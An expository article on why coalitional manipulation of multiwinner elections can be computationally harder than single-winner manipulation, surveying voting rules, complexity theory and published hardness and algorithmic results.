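# Coalitional manipulation of multiwinner elections: why it is computationally harder than manipulation for a single winner

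## Elections, manipulation and computational difficulty

A multiwinner election fills several seats from a single round of ballots. City councils, prize juries and hiring panels can all be chosen or run this way. A voter can sometimes get a better result by casting a ballot that misstates their preferences, and voters who coordinate their false ballots can achieve more than any of them could alone. Working out which false ballots to cast is a computational problem, and its difficulty depends on the voting rule, the group's aim and, less obviously, the number of seats.

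*On Coalitional Manipulation for Multiwinner Elections* (Bredereck, Kaczmarczyk and Niedermeier, 2019) gives the example of a university jury that picks two pieces of music for a graduation ceremony. Seven jurors choose from six pieces: two by Beethoven, two by Mozart, and two modern ones, from the game *Final Fantasy* and the film *Pirates of the Caribbean*. Each juror approves two pieces, and the two with the most approvals win. When everyone votes sincerely, the three junior jurors approve the modern pieces, two of the four senior jurors approve the Mozart pieces, and the other two approve the Beethoven pieces. The modern pieces win with three approvals each, while each classical piece gets two.

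The four seniors, who meet every Friday evening, want to prevent this. They all agree to approve one Beethoven piece (the Fifth Piano Concerto) and one Mozart piece (the Clarinet Concerto). Those two pieces now win with four approvals each, since the modern pieces still have three.

The m = 6 pieces are the candidates, and the k = 2 winners form the committee. (Bredereck and colleagues write "egroup", short for excellence-group, because in hiring a "committee" usually means the people who vote.) The r = 4 seniors form a coalition of manipulators, voters who may cast any ballot, true or false, to improve the result. The n = 3 juniors are honest voters, and researchers usually assume that the coalition knows their ballots exactly. This assumption helps the manipulators, so a proof that their task is still hard is a stronger result.

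To put two pieces safely above three approvals, the seniors needed four approvals for each, which took all eight approvals on their four ballots. If one Mozart enthusiast had acted alone and swapped a Mozart piece for the Beethoven concerto, three pieces would have tied for the two places. The coalition also had to decide which two pieces to elect. The four classical pieces make six possible pairs, and the same eight approvals could have elected any of them, including both Mozarts or both Beethovens. One way to compare the pairs is to assign numbers to how much each senior likes each piece.

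### The voting rules

Most of the rules discussed here are scoring rules. Each position on a ballot carries a fixed number of points, a candidate's score is the sum over all ballots, and the k highest scorers win. Plurality, a rule for filling a single office, gives one point to the candidate at the top of each ballot and nothing to the rest. ℓ-Bloc gives one point to each of the top ℓ candidates on each ballot. It is called the single non-transferable vote (SNTV) when ℓ = 1 and Bloc, the jury's rule, when ℓ = k, the number of seats. For a single seat, SNTV and Bloc are both the same as plurality.

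The Borda rule uses each voter's whole ranking. With m candidates, the top one on a ballot gets m−1 points, the next m−2, and so on down to 0. Some papers count from m down to 1 instead, which adds the same amount to every candidate's score and doesn't change the result.

The choice of rule matters even when nobody changes a ballot. Suppose the jurors submit full rankings. The three juniors rank *Final Fantasy* first, then *Pirates*, the Beethoven concerto, the Beethoven symphony, the Clarinet Concerto and the other Mozart concerto. The four seniors, voting strategically, rank the Beethoven concerto first, then the Clarinet Concerto, the Beethoven symphony, the other Mozart concerto, *Final Fantasy* and *Pirates*. The scores are as follows.

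| Piece | SNTV | Bloc (ℓ = 2) | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beethoven, Piano Concerto No. 5 | 4 | 4 | 29 |
| Beethoven, Symphony No. 6 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Mozart, Clarinet Concerto | 0 | 4 | 19 |
| Mozart, "Jeunehomme" Concerto | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| *Final Fantasy* | 3 | 3 | 19 |
| *Pirates of the Caribbean* | 0 | 3 | 12 |

Bloc elects the seniors' two choices. SNTV elects the Beethoven concerto and *Final Fantasy*. The seniors cannot keep *Final Fantasy* out under SNTV, because two other pieces would each need four points to beat its three, and the seniors' four ballots provide only four points in total. Under Borda, the Beethoven concerto wins one place and the Clarinet Concerto and *Final Fantasy* tie for the other, so the outcome depends on how the rule breaks ties.

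### Manipulation is always possible, but someone has to compute it

Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that every single-winner rule using ranked ballots is open to manipulation if at least three candidates can win under it and no single voter dictates the result. A rule is open to manipulation if, for some combination of ballots, a voter can get a winner he or she prefers by submitting a false ranking. The Duggan–Schwartz theorem extends this result to rules that elect sets of winners. Under mild fairness conditions, a voter who judges a set by its best member, or one who judges it by its worst, can sometimes gain from a false ballot.

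Rothe's lecture slides *Preference Aggregation by Voting* illustrate single-winner manipulation with an 11-voter Borda election. Five voters rank the candidates a, b, c; five rank them b, a, c; and one ranks them c, a, b. Candidate a wins with 16 points to b's 15. If the five supporters of b instead vote b, c, a, then a drops to 11 points, b keeps 15, and b wins, although no voter's preferences have changed. Two of these supporters would have been enough to make b win, and one could have forced a tie.

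Since no reasonable voting rule can prevent manipulation, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, proposed that a rule might instead make the false ballot too laborious to find. They wanted a rule under which votes are easy to count but manipulation is computationally hard, even for a voter who already knows everyone else's preferences exactly.

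Copeland's method compares the candidates in pairs and scores each by pairwise wins minus losses. "Second-order" Copeland breaks a tie in favour of the candidate whose defeated opponents have the largest total Copeland score, and chess federations have used this tie-break or close variants of it. Officials can compute the winner quickly, but manipulation is harder because moving a rival down the ballot changes the scores of candidates whom other rivals have beaten, and those scores affect the tie-break. Even ranking one's favourite first can help its competitors. Bartholdi and colleagues proved that deciding whether a single voter can make a chosen candidate win under this rule is NP-complete, a term explained below. They also showed that the same problem is easy for plurality and Borda. Whether this kind of worst-case difficulty would stop anyone from manipulating a real election is disputed.

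### What "computationally hard" means

Complexity theory deals mostly with decision problems, which have a yes-or-no answer for every input. For one seat, the coalition's problem is to decide whether, given the candidates, the honest ballots, r blank ballots and a favoured candidate c, it can fill in the blanks so that c wins. For committees, the question is whether the coalition can reach a result worth at least some threshold q. Restricting the problem to yes or no loses little, since a coalition that can answer the question for any q can find the best achievable value by trying different thresholds.

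An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most some fixed power of the size of the input. Counting a Borda election takes polynomial time because it only requires adding up one number per candidate per ballot, or m(n + r) numbers. Trying every possible ballot takes more than polynomial time. With 20 candidates, a single Borda manipulator has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ rankings to choose from, and adding a 21st candidate multiplies that number by 21.

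Many problems lie between the two, with solutions that are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, not easy to find. The class NP consists of the decision problems where a "yes" answer comes with a certificate that a computer can verify in polynomial time. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), gives the example of finding a clique of 300 Facebook users, meaning a group who are all friends with one another. Checking every pair among 300 given names is trivial, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than going through all the groups of 300. Solutions to coalitional manipulation are also easy to check under any rule with an easy count, because anyone given the false ballots can tally them.

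A reduction translates one problem into another while preserving the answer. For example, swapping friendships and non-friendships in the friendship network turns a group of 300 mutual friends into a group of 300 mutual strangers, so a fast method for finding such groups of strangers would also find such groups of friends quickly. To show that manipulation is hard, a researcher must start from a problem already believed to be hard and translate it into a manipulation problem, so that a fast method for manipulation would also solve the original problem quickly.

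A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it in polynomial time, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. The clique problem is NP-complete, and so is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula built from clauses of three variables or their negations. If any NP-hard problem had a polynomial-time algorithm, every problem in NP would have one, and P would equal NP. Nearly everyone in the field expects P ≠ NP, but the question was still open in December 2026.

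In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted a related assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT needs time exponential in its number of variables. The refutation does not affect NP-hardness. For v variables, the new algorithms take time 2 to the power O(v log log v / √log v), which is slightly less than exponential but far more than polynomial. Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that they also bring no improvement for NP problems such as Travelling Salesman, because translating those into 3-SAT requires too many variables. The refutation did remove the basis for many finer claims about exactly how slow an algorithm must be. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) recover many of these, with slightly weaker exponents, from a 1990 hypothesis that the new algorithms do not refute.

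NP-hardness does not distinguish between an election with three manipulators and one with three thousand. Parameterized complexity is the study of whether a problem remains hard when a particular number, called the parameter, is small. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) if an algorithm solves it in time f(k) times a polynomial in the input size, where k is the parameter. The function f may grow very quickly, but it depends only on k.

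*Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (Molter, 2026) illustrates the idea with two problems on networks. In Vertex Cover, the task is to choose at most s people so that every friendship involves someone chosen. An algorithm can take any uncovered friendship, try each of its two members, since at least one must be in the solution, and repeat. After s choices there are at most 2ˢ branches, each requiring only polynomial work, so the problem is FPT for the parameter s. For Clique, the obvious method is to list all groups of s people, which takes time that has s in the exponent of the network's size. With 1,000 people and s = 10, Vertex Cover needs at most 1,024 final branches, while the list of groups for Clique has about 2.6 × 10²³ entries.

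Clique with the parameter s is the model W[1]-hard problem. The model W[2]-hard problem is Set Cover, for example deciding whether an employer can hire s job applicants who between them speak every language the firm needs. Researchers believe that neither problem is FPT. If FPT ≠ W[1], no W[1]-hard problem is FPT, just as no NP-hard problem can be solved in polynomial time if P ≠ NP. Both assumptions still stand after the events of October 2026. FPT ≠ W[1] is the stronger assumption, since P = NP would make both Clique and Set Cover FPT.

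Hardness proofs of this kind need a stricter reduction, in which the new parameter depends only on the old one. Finding s mutual strangers among N people is the same as finding a Vertex Cover of size N − s, because everyone outside a group of strangers covers all the friendships. This is a valid ordinary reduction, but it fails the stricter requirement because the size of the cover depends on N as well as s. When s is 10 and N is 1,000, the cover has 990 members, so an algorithm that is fast only for small covers does not help. For elections, the natural parameters are the number of manipulators r and the committee size k, which are often small in practice.

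### Three meanings of "harder"

The claim that committees are harder to manipulate than single-winner elections can mean three things, and they call for quite different evidence.

Manipulating a committee election is, in general, at least as hard as manipulating a single-winner election, because an election for one seat is a committee election with k = 1. If every manipulator values the favoured candidate at 1 and everyone else at 0, and the threshold q is 1, then the committee problem with k = 1 becomes the single-winner problem. So if a coalition's task is NP-hard for one seat under some rule, the general problem for that rule, in which k is part of the input, is NP-hard too. But this argument gives no reason to think that an election for ten seats is harder to manipulate than an election for one.

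Another source of difficulty is the number of possible targets. In a single-winner election with m candidates, a coalition can find out whom it can elect by testing each candidate. For committees of k members, testing every possible target takes "m choose k" tests. Fifty candidates give 50 possible single winners but 10,272,278,170 possible committees of ten. At a million tests a second, checking all those committees would take under three hours, but checking every committee of 20 from 100 candidates would take about 17 million years.

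Manipulation can be easy even when a coalition has many possible committees to aim for. To find the ten heaviest of fifty stones, you can weigh each one and sort them by weight, without weighing all of the roughly ten billion possible sets of ten. A similar approach works under ℓ-Bloc for coalitions that care only about their members' total utility. Bredereck and colleagues give an algorithm for this case that takes on the order of k²m²(n + r) steps and does not list the committees. For 50 candidates (m), ten seats (k) and 100 voters (n + r), that is roughly 25 million steps, up to a constant factor.

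In the remaining sense of "harder", a problem that is polynomial for one seat becomes NP-hard when the committee size k can grow. This happens under ℓ-Bloc. With one seat, ℓ-Bloc is ℓ-approval, and Lin showed in 2011 that a greedy algorithm then solves the coalition's problem in linear time. Every manipulator approves the favoured candidate, and the coalition spreads its remaining approvals over the others where they least harm that candidate's chances. For committees, Bredereck and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard under every tie-breaking rule they studied if the coalition wants its least satisfied member to do as well as possible.

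That goal differs from the goal of Lin's coalition, which had only one favourite to elect, but it does not by itself make manipulation hard. When there is one seat, the coalition can remove every candidate whom some member values below the threshold, then run the greedy algorithm once for each remaining candidate, at most m times in total. With several seats, the coalition cannot assess candidates separately, because a candidate worthless to one manipulator may still belong in the best committee if another winner makes up the loss.

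## Coalitions that want one winner: results from 1989 to 2014

When an election fills one seat, a coalition can state its aim by naming the candidate p it wants to win. The standard problem, constructive coalitional manipulation, is to decide whether, given the honest ballots, the r manipulators can fill in theirs so that p wins.

Assuming a single target candidate loses no generality, even if the manipulators disagree about who is best. They can test each of the m candidates and then use any method to choose among those they can elect.

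Under scoring rules, a coalition has an easier task if it only wants to stop a candidate from winning. It picks a rival, and every manipulator ranks that rival first and the unwanted candidate last. If this fails for every rival, no other votes will work. Other candidates may overtake both of them, but the unwanted candidate still loses, as Lin (2010) explains in *The Complexity of Manipulating k-Approval Elections*. Electing p is harder because p must finish ahead of every other candidate.

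Some papers count p as winning if it ties for first place, which amounts to breaking ties in the coalition's favour, and others require p to win alone. The choice rarely changes whether a problem is hard, but an exception appears below.

### Rules with fast methods

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick's 1989 paper, which proved that second-order Copeland is hard to manipulate, also contains a greedy algorithm for a single manipulator under many other rules. The manipulator ranks the candidate they want to win, p, first and fills in the rest of the ballot from the top down. Each place goes to any remaining candidate who would not beat p if ranked there. If every remaining candidate would beat p, the algorithm reports that p cannot win.

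This method finds a successful ballot whenever one exists, provided that a candidate's score depends only on which candidates are ranked below them on the ballot, and never falls when more are. Suppose the algorithm gets stuck with a set U of candidates still to place, although some other ballot B would elect p. Let c be the member of U ranked highest on B. Since B ranks at least the rest of U below c, putting c in the next free place on the unfinished ballot gives c no higher a score than B does. c does not beat p under B, so the algorithm could have put c in that place and was not stuck. Plurality, Borda, Copeland and maximin (explained below) all meet the condition. Second-order Copeland does not, because of its tie-break.

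When there are several manipulators, their ballots interact, because points that one gives to a rival reduce how many the others can safely give. Under ℓ-approval, the manipulators can handle this by voting in turn, each approving p and the ℓ−1 other candidates with the fewest approvals so far. Lin credits this method to Zuckerman, Procaccia and Rosenschein (2009), in *Algorithms for the coalitional manipulation problem*, and notes that it can be proved correct by induction on the number of manipulators.

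A direct count also shows why the problem is easy. Let s(c) be the number of honest approvals for candidate c. If all r manipulators approve p, its final score is s(p) + r. A rival c can then receive at most s(p) + r − s(c) more approvals without overtaking p, and at most r in any case, because each ballot can approve c only once. The coalition must place its remaining r(ℓ−1) approvals within these limits. It can succeed exactly when no rival is already above s(p) + r and the rivals' limits add up to at least r(ℓ−1). To construct the ballots, the coalition can take the rivals one at a time and assign each one's approvals to successive ballots in rotation, so that no ballot gets the same candidate twice.

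Lin gives an example for veto, the rule under which each voter marks one candidate (equivalent to approving all the others) and the candidate with the fewest marks wins. Among 100 honest voters, 40 veto x, 35 veto y and 25 veto z. A coalition of 22 more voters prefers x to y and y to z. If they vote sincerely, they all veto z, and y wins with 35 vetoes. For x to win outright with 40 vetoes, y and z need at least 41 each, which happens only if 6 of the coalition veto y and the other 16 veto z.

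Schulze's rule, which Debian and the Wikimedia Foundation use, looks much harder to manipulate. The margin of x over y is the number of voters who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x. A chain is a sequence of candidates from x to y, and its strength is the smallest margin of any candidate over the next. A candidate wins if, for every opponent, its strongest chain to that opponent is at least as strong as the opponent's strongest chain back. Every new ballot changes all the margins, and therefore the strength of many chains.

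Gaspers, Kalinowski and colleagues (2013), in *Coalitional Manipulation for Schulze's Rule*, nevertheless found a polynomial-time algorithm for coalitions of any size. They first proved that if a coalition can make p win, it can do so with every manipulator casting the same ballot. Take any ballots that elect p, and choose a strongest chain from p to each other candidate. The candidates can be ranked so that all these chains run down the ranking and candidates with stronger chains back to p come earlier. If every manipulator switches to this ranking, no chosen chain from p gets weaker and no candidate's strongest chain back to p gets stronger, so p still wins.

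The coalition then needs to find only one ballot. For each rival x, the algorithm keeps an upper limit on the strength of any chain from x to p in an election that p wins. The limit starts at the present strength plus r, the most that r ballots can add. The algorithm lowers the limit if p could not have an equally strong chain to x, or could have one only through candidates with lower limits. It also lowers the limit if another candidate y has a lower limit and is certain to keep a large margin over x, because y could otherwise have too strong a chain to p through x. If a limit falls below any strength that r ballots could produce, p cannot win. Otherwise the manipulators put p first and rank the rest in descending order of their limits, taking some care over how they order candidates with equal limits.

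### Rules that are hard for one manipulator

The single transferable vote (STV) fills one seat in rounds. In each round, every ballot counts for its highest-ranked remaining candidate, and the candidate with the fewest votes drops out, until someone wins. Bartholdi and Orlin proved in 1991 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a single manipulator can make a given candidate p win under STV. Menton and Singh (2018) go through the proof in *Manipulation Can Be Hard in Tractable Voting Systems Even for Constant-Sized Coalitions*.

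The reduction starts from Exact Cover by 3-Sets, the problem of deciding whether, given 3h elements and a list of N triples of them, some h triples contain every element exactly once. It builds an election in which p has 12N first-place votes and its main rival w has 12N − 1. Every voter who does not rank p first ranks w directly above p, so p can gain votes only after w has dropped out. Each element becomes a candidate with 12N − 2 votes, and most of those ballots rank w next. If any element candidate drops out before w, w collects those votes and p loses. The manipulator must therefore get at least two extra votes to every element candidate.

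These votes come from a pair of "switch" candidates for each triple. If the first switch is eliminated, two of its votes go to each of the three elements in the triple. If the second is eliminated, two votes go to an additional candidate, who starts with 10N + 2h and also has to reach 12N. Each pair of switches is preceded by a pair of weak candidates with equal scores, and the manipulator's ballot decides which of these two is eliminated first. That candidate's votes then decide which switch is eliminated. The other weak candidate is eliminated next, and the manipulator's ballot passes to its next choice, which settles the next triple.

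A ballot is thus a set of N yes-or-no decisions, one for each triple. Every element must be in at least one chosen triple, so the manipulator has to choose at least h triples. The additional candidate needs two votes from each of at least N − h unchosen triples, so the manipulator can choose at most h. The chosen triples meet both conditions only if they form an exact cover.

In 2009, Xia, Zuckerman and colleagues proved in *Complexity of Unweighted Coalitional Manipulation Under Some Common Voting Rules* that manipulating ranked pairs is also NP-complete for one manipulator. This rule sorts the pairwise victories from the largest margin to the smallest and accepts them in that order, skipping any that would form a cycle with those already accepted. The winner is the candidate with no accepted defeat. One ballot can change the order of two victories with similar margins, which may change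 which victories are skipped throughout the rest of the list.

*Complexity of and Algorithms for the Manipulation of Borda, Nanson's and Baldwin's Voting Rules* (Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues, 2014) also covers two elimination versions of Borda. In each round, Baldwin's rule removes the candidate with the lowest Borda score, while Nanson's rule removes every candidate with a below-average score. Both rules then recalculate the scores among the remaining candidates. Manipulation by a single voter is NP-complete under both rules, although it is easy under ordinary Borda.

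### Coalitions with weighted votes

In some elections votes have different weights, as at a shareholders' meeting. A voter of weight 5 counts as five identical voters. Conitzer, Sandholm and Lang showed in 2007 that weights can make manipulation hard even with only a few candidates. According to the summary by Zuckerman and colleagues, the weighted problem with a constant number of candidates is NP-complete for Borda, veto, maximin, Copeland and plurality with runoff.

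Veto with three candidates shows the reason. Suppose p has already received vetoes of total weight 8, the rivals a and b have received none, and the manipulators have a total weight of 16. If p wins ties, the manipulators must give a and b vetoes of weight 8 each. Manipulators with weights 7, 5, 3 and 1 can do this by splitting into 7 + 1 and 5 + 3, but manipulators with weights 6, 6, 3 and 1 cannot, despite having the same total. Deciding whether a list of numbers splits into two parts with equal sums is the Partition problem, which is NP-complete.

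This problem is hard only when the weights are large. If they are small, a computer can tabulate every total that some subset of the manipulators reaches and check whether the required total is among them. *New Approximations for Coalitional Manipulation in Scoring Rules* treats small weights and unrestricted weights as separate cases.

When votes are unweighted and can be counted in polynomial time, manipulation cannot be hard for a constant number of candidates. With m candidates there are only m! possible rankings, and it matters only how many of the r manipulators cast each one. There are therefore at most (r + 1) to the power m! combinations to try, which is polynomial in r if m is constant. Lin warns that an algorithm that tries them all is of little practical use for moderate m. With five candidates, the exponent is already 120. Still, every hardness proof for such rules with unweighted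 votes must let the number of candidates grow.

A few rules remain easy to manipulate even when votes are weighted. Under plurality, every manipulator votes for p. In a cup, or knockout tournament of pairwise contests, an algorithm can start from the first round and work out who could win each part of the draw. Rothe gives proofs that manipulation is easy under both rules, and under Copeland and maximin with three candidates.

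Copeland with three candidates is the exception, because its complexity depends on how ties are treated. Gaspers and colleagues note that the weighted problem can be solved in polynomial time if p must win alone, but is NP-hard if a tie for first place is enough, even though that goal is easier to achieve. When p must win alone, any coalition that can succeed can do so with identical ballots, so there is no need to search for a way to divide the weights among different ballots.

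### Maximin and two manipulators

Maximin scores each candidate by the smallest number of voters who prefer it to any one opponent. The greedy algorithm solves the manipulation problem for one manipulator, but Xia and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete for two or more.

Their reduction starts from a network of one-way links with two starting points, u and v, and two destinations, u′ and v′. The problem is to decide whether a path from u to u′ and a path from v to v′ can avoid sharing any point. In the election, every point of the network is a rival of p. A rival falls behind p only if it does badly enough against some opponent, and the honest ballots determine which opponents can make this happen. For most rivals, the manipulators must all rank the same point above the rival, and that point must link to it. At least one manipulator must rank v′ above u, and at least one must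 rank u′ above v.

We trace the links backwards from v′, each time going to the point that all the manipulators rank higher. The trace cannot end at u, because then every manipulator would rank u above v′, and one of them has to rank v′ above u. So it ends at v. In the same way, the trace from u′ ends at u. The two traces cannot meet, because from a shared point they would follow the same links and end at the same point.

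If the network has two separate paths, one manipulator can list the path from u before the path from v, and another can list them in the opposite order. A lone manipulator would need both orders on one ballot, which is impossible, so this construction works only with two or more manipulators.

Manipulating Copeland's method is also easy for one manipulator and NP-complete for two, whatever fraction of a point a tied pairwise contest is worth, except possibly one half. Menton and Singh list that case as unresolved.

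### Why Borda is hard for two manipulators

The complexity of manipulating Borda took longer to settle. Researchers knew that the problem was hard with weighted votes and easy for one manipulator, and Zuckerman, Procaccia and Rosenschein had conjectured that it was NP-complete for unweighted coalitions. In 2010 Xia, Conitzer and Procaccia still called Borda "the glaring exception" among prominent rules. In 2011 two groups independently proved that the problem is NP-complete for a coalition of two: Betzler, Niedermeier and Woeginger, and Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues, the latter in *Complexity of and Algorithms for Borda Manipulation*.

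Every manipulator should obviously put p first. If s(c) now stands for candidate c's Borda score from the honest ballots, p finishes with s(p) + r(m−1) points. A rival c can therefore receive up to

g(c) = s(p) + r(m−1) − s(c)

points from the coalition without overtaking p. Davies and colleagues call g(c) the gap of c. In this proof ties go to the coalition, so a rival may fill its gap completely. The manipulators must also use all their points, because a ranking gives out m−2, m−3, ..., 0 below first place whether they want it to or not. Under ℓ-approval the spare points were all of the same size, so comparing totals was enough. Here they have different sizes, and the coalition has to fit them into the gaps.

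Suppose an election has five candidates, p, a, b, c and d, and two honest ballots, which rank them d, b, c, a, p and c, a, d, b, p. The honest scores are 4 for a, 4 for b, 6 for c, 6 for d and 0 for p. Two manipulators who rank p first raise its score to 8, leaving a, b, c and d behind by 4, 4, 2 and 2 points. Each manipulator must still give these four candidates 3, 2, 1 and 0 points in some order. The two ballots therefore add 12 points, which equals the sum of the gaps, so all four must finish with exactly 8 points if none is to overtake p.

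A gap of 2 can be filled as 1 + 1, 0 + 2 or 2 + 0, with the first manipulator's points written first. Suppose the coalition fills c's gap with 1 + 1 and d's with 0 + 2. The first manipulator then has 2 and 3 left and the second has 0 and 3, and no pairing of these gives 4 and 4. Using 2 + 0 for d also fails. So the coalition must fill one of the small gaps with 0 + 2 and the other with 2 + 0. Each manipulator then has 1 and 3 left, which fill the larger gaps as 1 + 3 and 3 + 1. The ballots p, b, d, a, c and p, a, c, b, d assign these points. All five candidates finish with 8 points and p wins the tie.

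With four rivals it is easy to try every possibility. The general problem, called Permutation Sum, is to decide whether, given t whole numbers X₁, ..., X_t that add up to t(t+1), there are two orderings σ and π of the numbers 1 to t such that σ(i) + π(i) = X_i for every i. (Adding 1 to each point score in the example gives the case t = 4 with targets 6, 6, 4 and 4.) Yu, Hoogeveen and Lenstra proved in 2004, in a paper on scheduling jobs on two machines, that Permutation Sum is NP-complete even if the numbers are small.

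To prove Borda hard, Davies and colleagues turn any list X₁, ..., X_t into an election with t + 3 candidates. They are p, a rival a_i for each number X_i, a blocker b and a harmless candidate z. The honest ballots produce these scores, where C is a constant:

| Candidate | Honest score | Gap with two manipulators |
|---|---|---|
| p | C | none |
| a_i, for i = 1, ..., t | C + 2(t+2) − X_i | X_i |
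| b | C + 2(t+2) | 0 |
| z | at most C | at least 2(t+2) |

First place is worth t + 2 points, so p can reach at most C + 2(t+2), and only if both manipulators put it first. The blocker b already has that score, so both manipulators must put b last, where it gets no points. On each ballot, z and the t rivals a_i then get the remaining scores, 1 to t + 1.

On the two ballots together these scores add up to (t+1)(t+2). The most that z can take is t + 1 from each ballot, or 2(t+1) in total, so the rivals a_i receive at least

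(t+1)(t+2) − 2(t+1) = t(t+1)

points. But their gaps also add up to t(t+1), because the numbers X_i do. So z must get t + 1 on both ballots, and each a_i must get exactly X_i. What remains on each ballot is an ordering of 1 to t, and the two orderings add up to the targets. A successful manipulation therefore solves Permutation Sum.

Conversely, if σ and π solve Permutation Sum, the first manipulator gives t + 2 points to p, t + 1 to z, σ(i) to each a_i and 0 to b, and the second does the same with π. Then b and every a_i tie with p, and z ends at least two points behind. Since ties go to the coalition, p wins.

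Davies and colleagues then build honest ballots with the required scores from pairs of ballots. The first ballot in a pair ranks a chosen candidate first, z second and the others after them in a fixed order. The second ranks the others in reverse order, then the chosen candidate, then z. The reversal gives all the others the same total, while the chosen candidate gets one point more than they do and z gets one point less. Repeating such pairs raises each candidate by the required amount. The number of ballots stays polynomial because the targets are small.

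Betzler, Niedermeier and Woeginger start from the same problem, but their proof needs only three honest ballots, though it uses many additional candidates. Davies and colleagues conclude from this that manipulation is not fixed-parameter tractable in the number of voters, because it is already NP-complete with five ballots, three from honest voters and two from manipulators.

The proof covers exactly two manipulators. Hardness follows when the number of manipulators, r, is part of the input, since r may be 2, but it does not automatically follow when r is fixed at a larger number. *New Complexity Results on Coalitional Manipulation of Borda* (2020), which studies two manipulators against two honest voters, one of them weighted, still describes the case of more than two manipulators as open.

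### One manipulator more than necessary

Before anyone proved that manipulating Borda is hard, Zuckerman and colleagues showed that a simple method almost solves the problem. The manipulators fill in their ballots one after another. Each puts p first and ranks the other candidates in reverse order of their current scores, so that the strongest rival gets no points. If r manipulators can elect p, this method elects p with at most r + 1.

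In the five-candidate election above, the method needs the extra manipulator. The rivals a, b, c and d start with 4, 4, 6 and 6 points. The first ballot gives 3 points to a, 2 to b, 1 to c and 0 to d, which leaves a and c with 7 and b and d with 6. The second ballot must give 3 points to b or d, who then has 9 and beats p's 8. A third ballot brings p to 12, while no rival gets more than 10.

The proof that one extra ballot is always enough compares p with a group of its strongest rivals. The group includes the rivals who start with the highest score, everyone the method ever ranks below one of them, everyone it ranks below those, and so on. The method always puts these candidates in the bottom places, so it gives the group as few points as any set of ballots could. If r manipulators can elect p at all, p must also finish above the group's average score under the greedy method.

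An individual member of the group may still be ahead of p, but not by much. The method keeps ranking the leading rivals low, so neighbouring scores within the group differ by at most one point, and the highest score is at most (m−2)/2 above the average. One more manipulator adds m−1 points to p and at most (m−2)/2 to the group's average. The highest-scoring rival then has at most m−2 points more than the group's old average, whereas p was already above that average and has gained m−1, so p wins.

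Only the smallest coalition that can succeed is therefore hard to recognise. A coalition with one more member than it needs is certain to succeed if it uses the greedy method. For maximin, Zuckerman and colleagues proved the weaker guarantee that the greedy method needs at most twice as many manipulators as necessary.

Davies and colleagues improved on the greedy method in most of their tests by dropping the requirement to complete one ballot before starting the next. They proved that the coalition can pool its points, with r copies of each score from 0 to m−1. If it can give every candidate r scores from the pool without exceeding any candidate's gap, it can always rearrange them into r proper rankings with the same totals. One of their methods, Largest Fit, gives the largest remaining score to the candidate with the lowest current total who still needs one. In the five-candidate election,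 it gives a and b 3 points each, then c and d 2 each, then a and b 1 each, then c and d 0. Every rival ends with 8, and two manipulators are enough.

Largest Fit has no guarantee like that of the greedy method, and Davies and colleagues constructed elections in which it uses arbitrarily many more manipulators than necessary. Another of their methods, Average Fit, also takes into account how many scores each candidate still needs. It found the smallest possible coalition in about 99% of randomly generated elections.

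### The one-winner results by rule

The table collects the main results up to 2014. "Any" means the result holds for any number of manipulators, and "unlimited" means the hardness proof needs coalitions of growing size. Five of the rules are hard to manipulate even for a lone manipulator with an unweighted vote, and three more are hard for two manipulators. These problems are NP-complete even though there is only one seat to fill and the coalition doesn't have to choose among committees.

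| Rule | Ballots | Coalition size | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality, cup | unweighted or weighted | any | polynomial |
| ℓ-approval with ℓ ≥ 2, veto | unweighted | any | polynomial |
| ℓ-approval with ℓ ≥ 2, veto | weighted | unlimited | NP-complete |
| Plurality with runoff | unweighted | any | polynomial |
| Plurality with runoff | weighted | unlimited | NP-complete |
| Schulze | unweighted | any | polynomial |
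| Schulze, constant number of candidates | weighted | any | polynomial |
| Borda | unweighted | 1 | polynomial |
| Borda | unweighted | 2 | NP-complete |
| Borda | weighted | unlimited | NP-complete |
| Maximin | unweighted | 1 | polynomial |
| Maximin | unweighted | 2 or more | NP-complete |
| Maximin | weighted | unlimited | NP-complete |
| Copeland | unweighted | 1 | polynomial |
| Copeland, tie not worth ½ point | unweighted | 2 or more | NP-complete |
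| Second-order Copeland | unweighted | 1 | NP-complete |
| STV | unweighted | 1 | NP-complete |
| Ranked pairs | unweighted | 1 | NP-complete |
| Baldwin, Nanson | unweighted | 1 | NP-complete |

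## One manipulator and several seats: results from 2007 to 2013

For nearly two decades after Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick's paper, computational work on manipulation dealt only with elections for one seat. Procaccia, Rosenschein and Zohar (2007) extended it to committees in *Multi-Winner Elections*, starting with a single manipulator.

Procaccia and colleagues first had to define what the manipulator wants. Naming a favourite is enough when there is one seat, but with k seats the manipulator may want one particular person on the committee, a complete list of winners, or something in between. They therefore give the manipulator a utility function that assigns an integer, possibly negative, to each candidate, and they value a committee at the sum of its members' utilities. The problem is to decide whether the manipulator can cast a ballot that produces a committee with a total utility of at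 least q.

Ties are broken against the manipulator, so if several candidates tie for the last seats, those with the lowest utility to the manipulator are elected. When there is only one seat, this means the favoured candidate must win without a tie.

### Why the model needs utilities

A manipulator's ranking of the candidates does not always determine which of two committees the manipulator prefers. Suppose the manipulator prefers a to b, b to c and c to d, and the committee has two seats. Obraztsova, Zick and Elkind (2013), in *On Manipulation in Multi-Winner Elections Based on Scoring Rules*, point out that this ranking leaves open whether {a, d} is better than {b, c}. If the four candidates are worth 10, 3, 2 and 0 to the manipulator, {a, d} is better, with a total of 10 against 5. If they are worth 10, 9, 8 and 0, which fits the same ranking, {b, c} is better, with a total of 17 against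 10.

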